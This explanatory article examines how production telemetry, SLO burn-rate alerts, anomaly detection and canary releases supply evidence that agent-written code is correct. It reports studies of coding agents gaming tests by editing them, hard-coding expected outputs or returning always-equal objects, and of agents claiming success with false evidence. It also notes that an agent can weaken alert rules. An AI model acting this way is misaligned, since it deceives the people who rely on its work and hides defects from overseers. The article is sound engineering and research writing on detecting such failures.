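# Production monitoring, canary releases and runtime invariant checks as evidence that agent-written code is correct

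## Tests, coding agents and the path from merge to production

Production monitoring is the practice of measuring software while real users depend on it. "Production" means the live system, as opposed to the machines on which engineers write and try out code. Engineers have long used these measurements to keep services running, by finding out that a site is slow or down before too many customers do. The measurements also provide evidence about whether the code is correct. A jump in failed requests just after a new version goes live is evidence of a defect in that version. An uneventful week is some evidence that the version has no defects, though how much depends on what the measurements can detect.

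This kind of evidence matters more as AI systems write more code. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and proposes or merges changes. People who rely on its work need a correctness anchor, a source of evidence about whether the code does what it should, and they usually use the test suite.

### What a passing test establishes

A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For an online shop, a test might submit an order for two books at £10 each and check that the total is £20. A project's tests, often thousands of them, make up its test suite. Many teams use an automated system, called continuous integration, to run the suite on every proposed change and block the change if a test fails.

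A passing test shows only that the chosen inputs gave the expected outputs on the test machine on that occasion. Those inputs are usually a tiny sample of the possible ones. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all. The expected outputs come from whoever wrote the test, who may have misunderstood the requirement. The test machine also differs from production. To keep tests fast and repeatable, programmers replace databases and payment providers with stand-ins (often called mocks) that return fixed answers, so the tests cover only the failures of outside services that somebody thought to imitate.

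Teams often summarise a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, but a test can execute a line without checking that it works correctly. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a practitioner's account of building an internal dashboard with AI, describes a file with no tests of its own that still showed 100% statement coverage because a broad test of the whole application ran its lines. The developer then tried mutation testing, in which a tool plants small errors in the code and reruns the suite to see whether any test fails. In that file, 13 planted errors caused no test to fail.

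Existing tests often don't even run much of the code that agents change. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (code changes proposed for merging) from five coding agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines.

### How coding agents weaken the evidence

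Human programmers also write tests that check too little, but agents put more pressure on the tests. An agent typically edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again until the tests pass. Passing becomes the goal of the work as well as the measure of it, and code can pass without being correct. An agent games a check when it makes the check report success without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure, whether by intent or as a result of training.

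The crudest way for an agent to pass a failing test is to change the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to tests, sample data, assertions, skip markers and expected outputs. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily agents cheat on tests. They altered tests to contradict the written specification, told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one variant built from real multi-file projects, and 2.9% in a similar variant built from self-contained programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer the test demanded, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything. Making the test files read-only prevented the editing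 but not the other tricks. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, and tests that contradict the specification are artificial, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents do in ordinary work, though the list of tricks is less dated.

Agents can special-case an entire program to pass its tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, and held back tests that combined the features. On one task, a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex produced a 2,900-line table that paired each visible test program with its precomputed output. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent had earlier found a genuine 7,900-line compiler, but didn't select it because it scored only 53% on the visible tests. Deliberate exploits like this were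 rare. Much more often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed in combination. One SQL database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Agents also don't seem to delete tests wholesale in the work that teams accept. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and at equal size, the odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high for pull requests with agent involvement as for those without, depending on the kind of change. Pull requests with agent involvement also modified existing tests less often and added new ones more often. The data cover only merged changes, so they exclude any pull request that a reviewer rejected for deleting or weakening tests. Even so, the results are a reason to look closely at the tests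 that agents add.

When an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can enter both. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past pull requests to three scientific and data-analysis libraries, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the new tests asserted the faulty behaviour as correct. Such a test passes while the fault remains and fails when somebody fixes it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, and an ordinary test generator would have discarded those because it keeps only tests that pass on the current code. Planted faults are a proxy for real ones. A stronger model might guess the intended behaviour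 more often, but it would still be guessing if it relied mainly on the code to work out what the code should do.

An agent's own passing tests were weak evidence of correct code in *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 10 agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 73 tasks reconstructed from the histories of real repositories. Each task asked for one feature in 2 to 10 successive stages. The agent received one specification at a time and built on its own earlier code. After each stage the researchers ran hidden tests and did not tell the agent the result. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Across all agents, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, only about two percentage points more than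 the 50.4% of all stages that did. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent declared the failure unrelated to its change or older than it, but in only 23 of those 321 had it rerun the test on the earlier code to check.

Three language models labelled the transcripts behind these figures, and a researcher who labelled 60 of the relevant stages without seeing the models' labels agreed with them on 56. The hidden tests also seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 stages where a thorough-looking self-test passed but the hidden tests failed, the specifications stated or implied the missed behaviour in 46 cases, and the starting code implied it in the other 14. The agents received no outside feedback, which makes the setting harsher than most teams' practice, but it matches the case of an agent left alone to extend a feature.

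An agent's closing report can be even less reliable. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected runs of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three agent frameworks on 89 command-line tasks. Two people annotated each of the 1,184 failed runs, starting from a language model's draft. In 26% of the failed runs, or about 17% of all 1,794 runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with false evidence. The models date from 2025, and the figure may not apply to their successors. In one run, a command to enter the project's directory failed without printing an error. The agent continued as if the command had worked, built an entire website in the wrong place, and saw its first error message 21 steps later.

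### The order service

The same pattern, in which the absence of an error passes for success, can end up inside the code that an agent ships. Suppose that an online shop's order service handles 1,000 requests a second. For each order it writes the payment to a ledger, a separate system that records money received, and then answers the customer. In 1 request in 10,000 the write to the ledger times out. The old code let the timeout surface as an error, and the customer could try again. A coding agent, at work on the service's error handling, replaces it with this:

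```python
def place_order(order):
    try:
        ledger.write(order.payment)
    except LedgerTimeout:
        pass
    return success("Order confirmed")
```

The new version catches the exception (the signal a program raises when an operation fails), ignores it and returns success. The customer sees a confirmed order, but the ledger has no entry for the payment. This is a silent failure, in which the software continues and reports success. The example assumes that the write to the ledger failed, though in a real timeout the ledger may have recorded the payment and only its reply was lost.

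All the tests pass, and nobody has edited or special-cased any of them. They use a stand-in ledger that always responds immediately, so they never simulate a timeout, and they run every line of the function apart from the `except` branch. If the team notices the uncovered branch and asks the agent to test it, the agent could well write a test asserting that a timeout leads to "Order confirmed", which is the kind of test that Charoosaei and colleagues counted. That test will fail once somebody fixes the code.

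At 1,000 requests a second, the defect occurs on average once every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. If timeouts occur independently, the chance that *n* orders sent to the real ledger include at least one timeout is 1 − 0.9999^*n*. A suite that sent 500 orders would have about a 5% chance of triggering one, and it would need about 30,000 orders to reach 95%. Production handles that many in half a minute. Live traffic therefore runs the defective branch almost immediately, which is a great advantage over the suite, provided that something records the result.

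### From merge to production

Between the agent's edit and the customer lie several steps, and each produces evidence of a different kind from a different source.

| Step | What happens | Evidence, and who or what produces it | The order service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | The team accepts the change into the shared codebase | Test results, from tests that the agent may have written; approval from a human or AI reviewer | All tests pass |
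| Build | An automated system turns the codebase into a package that can run | Output of the compiler and similar tools, which come from outside the team | Succeeds, since ignoring an exception is legal code |
| Deployment | The system installs the package on production machines | Health checks: simple probes of whether each copy starts and answers | Every copy answers |
| Release | Users' requests begin to reach the new behaviour | Telemetry, from the infrastructure and from the program itself | Affected requests return success |
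| Rollback | An engineer or an automatic rule restores an earlier version or setting | Telemetry from before and after the change back | Timeouts produce errors again |

Deployment and release often happen together, but a team can separate them with a feature flag, a setting that turns a behaviour on or off for everyone or for selected users without a new deployment. The new order code can be on every production machine while the flag keeps all customers on the old code. The team can then turn the flag on for 1% of requests and wait.

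Waiting at 1% of traffic limits the blast radius, which is the number of users, requests or records that a defect reaches before somebody contains it. For the order service, 1% is 10 requests a second, and the ledger then misses a payment about every 17 minutes. This reduces both the damage and the evidence to a hundredth of what full traffic would produce. A team that watches for ten minutes is more likely than not to see no timeout.

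The team watches telemetry, which is the metrics, logs and traces that running software emits about itself. Metrics are numbers over time, such as errors per minute. Logs are records of single events, and traces follow one request through several services. Some telemetry comes from equipment outside the agent's control. For example, a load balancer, which distributes requests among the copies of a service, can count the response codes that come back. Much of the rest comes from statements inside the program, which an agent editing the program can add, change or remove. In the order service, neither source reveals the missing payments, because the service returns a success code and the `except` branch records nothing. They would show up in an accountant's month-end figures, or in a comparison of confirmed orders with ledger entries if somebody built that check.

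Once someone notices a defect, the remedy is rollback. Turning off a flag can take seconds, while redeploying an older package usually takes longer. Rollback also provides evidence about the cause, because a symptom that disappears when the old version returns probably came from the new one. But rollback restores only code and settings, and does not repair data the defect has affected. If the faulty order service runs at full traffic for six hours before somebody reverts it, the shop has about 2,160 confirmed orders with no payment in the ledger, and someone has to find them one by one.

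## Service-level objectives and anomaly alerts

Teams have to notice a defect before they can roll it back. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second produces more telemetry than anyone can read, so teams write rules that alert an engineer when the numbers look bad. An alert based on a service-level objective (SLO) compares the service with a target set in advance, while an anomaly alert compares a metric with its own past values.

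### How a team builds an objective

An objective starts with a service-level indicator (SLI), the fraction of events that went well:

SLI = good events / total events

Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the company's handbook for engineers who keep services running, recommends this form because it always ranges from 0%, when nothing works, to 100%, when nothing is broken. Engineers can then use the same alert rules and reports for every indicator.

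The team first chooses which event to count. For the order service, the natural choice is a request to place an order. Teams running other systems might count records passing through a data pipeline, or whole customer journeys from search to payment.

Next the team defines "good". Google separates the specification, which is the outcome that matters to users, from the implementation, which adds a way to measure it. For the order service, a sensible specification is the share of order requests that end with a confirmed order for the customer and a recorded payment for the shop. A typical implementation checks only the three-digit code that web servers attach to each response. A code of 200 means success, and codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed. The team counts every response outside the 500s as good. Google does the same in its worked example, a mobile phone game, and advises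 teams to begin with whatever indicator takes the least engineering work. Such an indicator is a proxy for the specification, and Google's *Service Level Objectives* accepts that a proxy is sometimes all a team can get. The agent's defect violates the specification, but the affected responses still count as good under the proxy.

The team also decides where to measure. Google Cloud describes this as a trade-off between how closely the measurement reflects the user's experience, how many of users' interactions it covers, and cost.

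| Measuring point | Strengths and weaknesses | Record of an order whose ledger write timed out |
|---|---|---|
| The server's own log | Cheap, but omits requests that never reach the server | Success |
| Load balancer | Counts failed responses even if the program logs nothing, but omits requests lost on the way in | Response code 200 |
| Code in the customer's browser or app | Closest to what the customer experiences, but needs extra code and a service to collect the results | Confirmation page shown |
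| Outside probe that places test orders | Detects that nobody can reach the site, but may miss faults that affect only some requests | Confirmation page shown |

Measuring closer to the user usually improves fidelity, but it doesn't help here because the customer sees a confirmation even though the payment is missing from the ledger. A probe could check the ledger after each test order, but at one test order a minute it would encounter a timeout only about once a week.

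Last, the team chooses a target and the period over which it applies. Google argues against a target of 100%. Components fail, and software changes cause more outages than anything else, so a team held to 100% could never release an update. For a first target, a team can round down its recent performance. In the game example, 97.123% of about 3.7 million requests succeeded over four weeks, and the proposed target is 97%. This is practical, but any defect already present when the team sets the target then counts as normal. Google prefers a rolling window of four weeks, which always contains the same number of weekends, though its alerting examples use 30 days.

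The target fixes the error budget, the share of bad events that the objective permits:

error budget = 1 − target

A target of 99.9% leaves an error budget of 0.1%. The order service handles about 2.59 billion requests in 30 days, so it may fail about 2.59 million of them and still meet the objective. Google recommends a written policy for what happens when the budget runs out. A common policy stops new features until the service is back within its objective. If a team merges many agent-written changes, such a policy slows all of them together, provided that the failures they cause count as bad events.

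### Burn rate and alert windows

A team that waited 30 days to learn whether it had met its objective would learn too late, so alerts use the speed at which the service is spending its budget:

burn rate = observed error rate / error budget

share of budget used = burn rate × (elapsed time / SLO window)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. With a 99.9% target, a burn rate of 14.4 means 14.4 × 0.1% = 1.44% of requests are failing. One hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so an hour at that rate uses 14.4/720 = 2% of the budget, and the whole budget lasts 50 hours. In a total outage, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes.

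Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, another chapter of the handbook, describes several alerting rules that work badly before recommending one. It compares them by precision (the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event), recall (the share of significant events that cause an alert), and how quickly alerts start and stop. The simplest rule alerts whenever the error rate over the last 10 minutes reaches 0.1%. It detects problems quickly, but could fire 144 times a day on a service that meets its objective. Averaging over 36 hours reduces the noise, but the alert keeps firing for 36 hours after a total outage. Another rule alerts only after the error rate has stayed high for an hour. It takes an hour to report a total outage and may never report one that comes and goes in five-minute bursts, although each burst uses almost 12% of the month's error budget.

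Google's recommended rule pages an engineer immediately if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The one-hour window shows that the failures have used a meaningful amount of budget, and the five-minute window confirms that they are still happening. The shorter window also lets the alert stop about five minutes after the failures do. Further pairs of windows catch slower problems, the slowest of which open a ticket to be handled during working hours.

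| Long window | Short window | Burn rate above | Budget used when the alert fires | Response | Failing orders per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page | 14.4 |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page | 6 |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket | 3 |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket | 1 |

The chapter is several years old, but the web page on alerting that accompanies Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, now in a rewritten second edition, still directs readers to it. Monitoring vendors have also adopted its numbers. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, for example, documents the same threshold of 14.4 and windows of one hour and five minutes.

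How fast such an alert arrives depends on how bad the failure is. If the service was healthy beforehand, the delay is roughly

time to alert = long window × (threshold burn rate / actual burn rate)

A total outage triggers a page after about 52 seconds. If 2% of requests fail, the burn rate is 20 and the page comes after 43 minutes. In either case, about 52,000 orders have failed by then, because the one-hour rule fires only after the service has used 2% of its error budget. In the talk *Measuring Reliability*, Google engineer Davidovič (2022) calls reliability a lagging indicator because it records what users have already experienced.

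Releasing a change to a small share of traffic also weakens these alerts. Suppose an agent's new version handles 1% of requests and fails on all of them. The error rate for the whole service is then 1% and the burn rate is 10, too low to trigger the one-hour rule. The six-hour rule pages someone, but only after about 3.6 hours. A team that releases gradually therefore needs to measure the new version separately and compare it with the old one.

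Services with few requests have the opposite problem. If a service receives 10 requests an hour and one fails, the error rate is 10% and the burn rate is 100. (Google's chapter gives 1,000, which appears to be a mistake.) That one failure uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and pages an engineer, possibly because a customer's connection dropped. Google suggests sending such services artificial requests, but warns that if a fault affects only real users, the successful artificial requests will hide it.

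Objectives and percentiles that cover hundreds of customers at once can also hide faults that affect only a few. Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* explains that many slowdowns in Jira, its project tracker, affect only a handful of very large customers. A separate objective for each customer would show these slowdowns, but it would bring back the small-number problem, since a customer who sends few requests can miss a target because of a single failure.

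### Anomaly alerts

An objective covers only the events somebody thought to define, and a service emits many other metrics, such as memory use, queue lengths and sales per minute. Few of these have an obvious right value, so an anomaly alert compares a metric with its own history instead.

The simplest kind builds a seasonal baseline. To judge the number of orders at 10:00 on a Monday, the detector collects the figures for 10:00 on previous Mondays and calculates their mean and standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. It then computes

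z = (current value − mean) / standard deviation

and raises an alert if z is above 3 or below −3, or whatever threshold the team has chosen. A lower threshold catches smaller changes and produces more false alarms. More elaborate detectors fit trends, or look for a change point, the moment at which a metric's average shifts.

Anomaly alerts can reveal defects that nobody foresaw, which makes them attractive for agent-written code. However, they detect departures from a baseline, not incorrect behavior, so they can flag a successful sale and miss a defect that was already present when the baseline was measured. A defect that spreads slowly enough can also become part of the baseline.

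False alarms are the larger practical problem, and they follow from the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose that the shop watches 5,000 metrics and checks each one every hour, which makes 120,000 checks a day. In two of those checks, a real defect has disturbed the metric. The detector catches 90% of disturbed metrics and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of healthy ones. On an average day it produces 1.8 true alerts and 120 false ones, so about 1.5% of its alerts are true. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a real disturbance, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false alarm rate on healthy checks, then

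precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 67,000 for even half of the alerts to be true. The assumed rate of 0.1% is optimistic. If a metric followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm rate of 0.27%, or 324 false alarms a day, and real metrics tend to have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

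The result depends heavily on *p*. *Modeling Anomaly Detection in Cloud Services* (2025), which estimates how detectors affect a service's speed and cost, assumes that anomalies make up 4% of cases. At that rate, the shop's detector would have 97% precision. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a team that doesn't know how common anomalies were in the test data.

Measurements from Meta match the pessimistic version of this calculation. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) described the company's systems for finding regressions in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*. Regressions are changes that make software slower or make it use more computing power. They reported that typical change-point algorithms would have a 99.7% false positive rate in Meta's production environment. Server failures, maintenance, load spikes and software updates shift metrics temporarily,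 for seconds or hours. Some lasting shifts are also harmless. When a programmer moves code from one subroutine (a named block of a program) to another, the second uses more processor time, but the total stays the same.

Meta's monitoring system, FBDetect, deals with the noise by measuring processor use for each subroutine separately, filtering out misleading shifts and merging alerts that have the same origin. This lets it find regressions as small as 0.005%. Meta's serverless platform, which runs short pieces of code on demand, has about 800 regressions a year, with a median size of 0.048%. Even small changes can therefore be detectable if a company has an enormous amount of data and engineers to build the filters. But a regression in processor use is much easier to detect than a wrong result, because servers already record their processor use.

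Reported false alarm rates are far lower among incidents, which have already gone to engineers for investigation, than in the raw output of an algorithm, which is what the Meta figure describes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 11.0% of the incidents that monitors detected in generative-AI services were false alarms, against 6.6% of those that people detected. The share of incidents reported by staff and customers rather than by monitors gives an idea of how much monitors miss. It was 13.7% in the provider's other cloud services and higher in the generative-AI services, many of which were still in development or preview.

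Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* warns that too many alerts also hide the real ones, because engineers who receive frequent pages start to skim or ignore them. It describes a period when the team behind Bigtable, one of Google's databases, received so many alerts about slow requests that it often missed the problems that were affecting users. The team turned off its email alerts and temporarily relaxed its objective, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults. Partly for such reasons, Google prefers simple rules and avoids what it calls "magic" systems that learn their own thresholds. It makes an exception for sudden changes in the number of user requests, because a simple rule detects them quickly and they usually indicate a severe problem.

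Other companies use software to filter alerts before engineers see them. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a filter for a gaming platform with tens of millions of users, where more than 10,000 rules had been producing 300,000 alerts a day. A learned model removed 95% of them, leaving about 15,000, or ten a minute. The system also proposed over 300 changes to the rules. Engineers accepted nearly 100, and the refined rules eliminated more than 50,000 false alarms a day. However, the 95% reduction doesn't show how many real problems the filter discarded, and anyone who can edit the rules, including a coding agent, can reduce the number of alerts.

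### The order service under both kinds of alert

Under the old code, each ledger timeout produced an error response. Assume for simplicity that the service had no other errors. The comparison with the agent's version then looks like this:

| | Old code | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger timeouts per day | 8,640 | 8,640 |
| Error responses per day | 8,640 | 0 |
| Indicator | 99.99% | 100% |
| Burn rate with a 99.9% target | 0.1 | 0 |
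| Budget used in 30 days | 10% | 0% |
| Confirmed orders with no payment in the ledger, per day | 0 | 8,640 |

The old code's burn rate of 0.1 was a tenth of the threshold for the slowest ticket alert, so the timeouts would not have alerted anyone even when the service reported them correctly. Not alerting was reasonable while customers saw an error and could try again. The agent's edit makes the consequences of a timeout much worse but improves the indicator. The team's dashboard shows the whole error budget unspent for the month, which under the usual policy is a reason to release more changes.

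A stricter target would have helped only before the edit. At 99.99%, the timeouts would have burned the budget at a rate of 1, just at the threshold of the slowest ticket rule. At 99.999%, the rate would have been 10, and someone would have received a page within about four hours. The drawback of a 99.999% target is that a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, which Google notes is shorter than many monitoring services' collection interval. After the edit, no target would help, because the service reports no bad events.

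Anomaly alerts do little better with the obvious metrics. The shop records about 60,000 payments a minute, and the edit removes at most six of them, from customers who would have seen the error and tried again. Even if orders arrived at random around a steady average, the count would have a standard deviation of about 245 a minute, so a drop of six would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

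The number of error responses is a more promising metric. It falls from six a minute to zero, and ten minutes without an error would be practically impossible by chance if the timeouts were still reaching customers as errors. An alert on falls as well as rises would fire within minutes, but many teams alert only on rises because fewer errors are normally good news. This team had asked the agent to work on error handling, so it would probably take the fall as a sign that the work had succeeded. In a service with several hundred other errors a minute, the fall would be hard to see.

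Google's monitoring chapter classifies this kind of failure, a success code with the wrong content, as an implicit error. According to the chapter, only end-to-end tests of the whole system can detect it. The chapter on building objectives suggests finding gaps in the objectives by comparing the error budget with support tickets and investigating any day with many tickets and no loss of budget. That check would be slow to find the order service's failure, because customers who receive a confirmation but no charge have little reason to complain, at least until the shop asks them to pay.

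The team could instead define a good event by its real specification, as a confirmed order with a matching payment in the ledger. The total then has to be the number of confirmed orders, because that count doesn't depend on the ledger. Google lists durability, the share of written records that can later be read, as an indicator for storage systems. For the ledger, that indicator would stay at 100%, because the missing payments were never written and so aren't in its total.

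With that definition, the indicator falls to 99.99% and the burn rate returns to 0.1. The defect now appears in the data, but it still triggers no alert because a 99.9% target allows the shop to lose one payment in every thousand. Meeting an objective shows that enough events were good under the definition and target that people chose. A shop that wants every payment recorded has to make that the rule instead.

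## Canary releases: comparing new and old versions on live traffic

A canary release lets a team measure a new version separately while releasing it gradually. *Canarying Releases*, another chapter of Google's handbook, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and an evaluation that helps the team decide whether to continue. The part of production that runs the new version is the canary, and the part that keeps the old one is the control. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners carried underground because dangerous gases affected the birds before they affected people.

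A canary release is a controlled experiment on live traffic. Like an anomaly alert, it can reveal defects that the tests don't cover, but it has a better baseline because it compares the new version with the old version running at the same time, rather than with figures from an earlier week.

### The procedure

For the order service, the team installs the agent's version on a few machines and sets the load balancer to send them a random 1% of requests. Every metric is labeled with the version that produced it. A program then compares the canary's failures and response times with the control's. If the canary does no worse, the team raises its share to perhaps 5%, then 25%, then 100%, repeating the comparison at each stage. The team rolls the canary back if it does worse, and pauses to investigate if the figures are unclear.

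An example from Google shows why the version labels matter. Its engineers set up a sample application whose new version fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The failure rate for the whole application is then 20% × 5% = 1%, which is hard to see on a graph of the service. Splitting the graph by version shows the new version failing 20% of its requests and the old one almost none.

Google suggests using different metrics at different stages. The team knows least about a release in its first stage, so that stage should be small and rely on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. The team can add noisier metrics in the larger stages, which supply enough data to interpret them.

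Large companies automate the comparison. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a service that evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day at Google. The tool that installs a change sends the service a list of the canary and control machines. The service collects metrics for both groups, usually over at least five minutes, and runs a statistical check on each metric. It returns a pass or fail, and one failed check fails the release. The installing tool then continues, rolls back or alerts a person.

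Its developers found it hard to measure the service's benefit. They considered ignoring some of its failure verdicts as an experiment, but too many other factors affect how bad an outage becomes. Instead they studied large outages that the service could have prevented but didn't, and added the missing features. They conclude that it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more outages among groups that don't use it. Those groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

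### Keeping the comparison fair

A team that can't split its traffic may replace the old version everywhere and compare the metrics before and after. This is risky because metrics also change for reasons unrelated to the release. Suppose the team releases a new order service at 9:00 on a Monday and failures triple. The new code may be at fault, or the morning's orders may have overloaded the ledger. If the old version were still handling some of the traffic, the team could check whether its failures had tripled too.

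Blue/green deployment has the same weakness. The team keeps two complete copies of the system and switches all traffic from one to the other. Switching back is easy, but the team is again comparing two different periods. It can get a proper control by moving traffic gradually and measuring both copies during the move.

Even a simultaneous control is rarely independent of the canary, because the two versions usually share databases, networks and other services. If the new order code sends ten times as many queries to the database, the database may slow down for both groups. The difference in their response times then stays small, even though the canary caused the slowdown. A shared cache, which stores recent results for reuse, can make the canary look better than the control. This happens if the new version writes cache entries that the old version can't read, which causes the control to fail.

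Customers can also carry the effects of a defect from one group to the other. Google describes a client whose first request goes to the canary, and the canary's response affects the content of the client's second request, which goes to the control. In the shop, the canary might confirm an order without recording the payment. When the customer later asks for a receipt, the old version can't find the payment and returns an error, which counts against the control. Assigning whole customers or devices to a version, rather than single requests, reduces this problem. Netflix's canary tests of its streaming application assign devices, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022).

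The canary and control groups can deteriorate together, so Google advises teams to check the service's absolute objectives as well as the difference between versions. It also warns that a failed comparison doesn't prove the canary is at fault. One common error is to use a metric that covers a longer period than the canary. For example, if a team judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, the metric includes errors from before the canary began.

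### Choosing what to compare

Existing service-level indicators are a sensible starting point because the team already chose them to reflect what users experience. Google recommends ranking the candidates by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, response codes and response times usually belong near the top. Processor use is less helpful because it can rise without affecting users. Every metric also needs a definition of acceptable behaviour that is strict enough to catch bad releases without blocking good ones.

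Google's experience supports using only a few metrics. Davidovič and Beyer found that good health metrics are surprisingly rare, and that weakly relevant ones gave poor results. Their service compares the two groups only in relative terms, which works badly for a metric that is normally zero, because a single event looks like an enormous increase. It also uses past releases to determine which failed checks are normal for a given program, and ignores those. This reduces false alarms, but if somebody keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the service eventually treats the anomaly as normal. A coding agent that retries every failed release could quickly cause this.

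The location of the measurement code also matters. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, from the delivery-kitchen company CloudKitchens, stresses the value of shared libraries that produce the same metrics in every service. These libraries handle a service's incoming requests and database calls, and they count failures whether or not the service's own code does. An agent that edits only the order service therefore leaves those counts intact.

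### How many requests a canary needs

Failures vary by chance, so the team needs a rule for deciding which differences to take seriously. The standard method compares two proportions. Let the canary fail *x*₁ of *n*₁ requests and the control *x*₀ of *n*₀, and let *p* be the failure rate of the two groups combined. Then

z = (*x*₁/*n*₁ − *x*₀/*n*₀) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀))

The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if the versions were equally good. If they are, z is below −1.96 or above 1.96 in about 5% of comparisons. Suppose the team compares its 1% canary with a control group of the same size, and each handles 12,000 orders in 20 minutes. If 12 orders fail in the canary and 2 in the control, z is 2.67, and the team has good reason to stop the release.

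The team can also work out in advance how many requests it needs. If *p*₀ is the control's true failure rate and *p*₁ the canary's, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The old order service fails 0.01% of requests because of ledger timeouts, and a canary with 1% of the traffic receives 10 requests a second. At these rates, the time needed to detect a difference depends on how much worse the new version is.

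| New version's failure rate | Requests needed by each group | Time on a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 30 | 3 seconds |
| 1% | 800 | 80 seconds |
| 0.1% | 10,600 | 18 minutes |
| 0.02% | 235,000 | 6.5 hours |
| 0.011% | 16.5 million | 19 days |

Canaries are therefore very good at catching badly broken releases but poor at catching small deteriorations. A version that doubles the failure rate could pass a canary of an hour or two unnoticed. A larger control group would speed up detection somewhat, but the main limit is still the small number of failures in the canary.

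### Checking while the data arrive

The calculation assumes that the team runs the test once, after the planned number of requests. In practice, engineers check the results much sooner and more often, because a bad canary harms customers for as long as it runs. Netflix had this problem with Kayenta, an open-source tool it developed with Google from its internal canary system (Kaul and Phillips, *Introducing Kayenta*). Kayenta's statistical tests were valid for a single use, but developers ran them repeatedly during a canary to catch problems early.

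Each check of a canary's data is another chance for a false alarm. If 20 checks were independent, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Successive checks share most of their data, so the rate rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured the effect in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* by simulating 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 observations for each version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated use, raised none.

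*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) gives a sequential test suited to failure counts. The test ignores successful requests and records only which version each failure came from. If both versions are equally likely to fail and the canary receives a share ρ of the traffic, the next failure comes from the canary with probability ρ. This remains true when traffic rises at lunchtime or the ledger fails more often for an hour, as long as the change affects both versions equally.

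The test keeps a running score. After *a* failures in the canary and *b* in the control, its simplest form is

score = (*a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!) / (ρ^*a* (1 − ρ)^*b*)

The score's denominator is the probability of the observed sequence of failures if the two versions are equally good. Its numerator is the average probability of that sequence if the canary's true share of the failures is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The score starts at 1 and grows as evidence of a difference accumulates.

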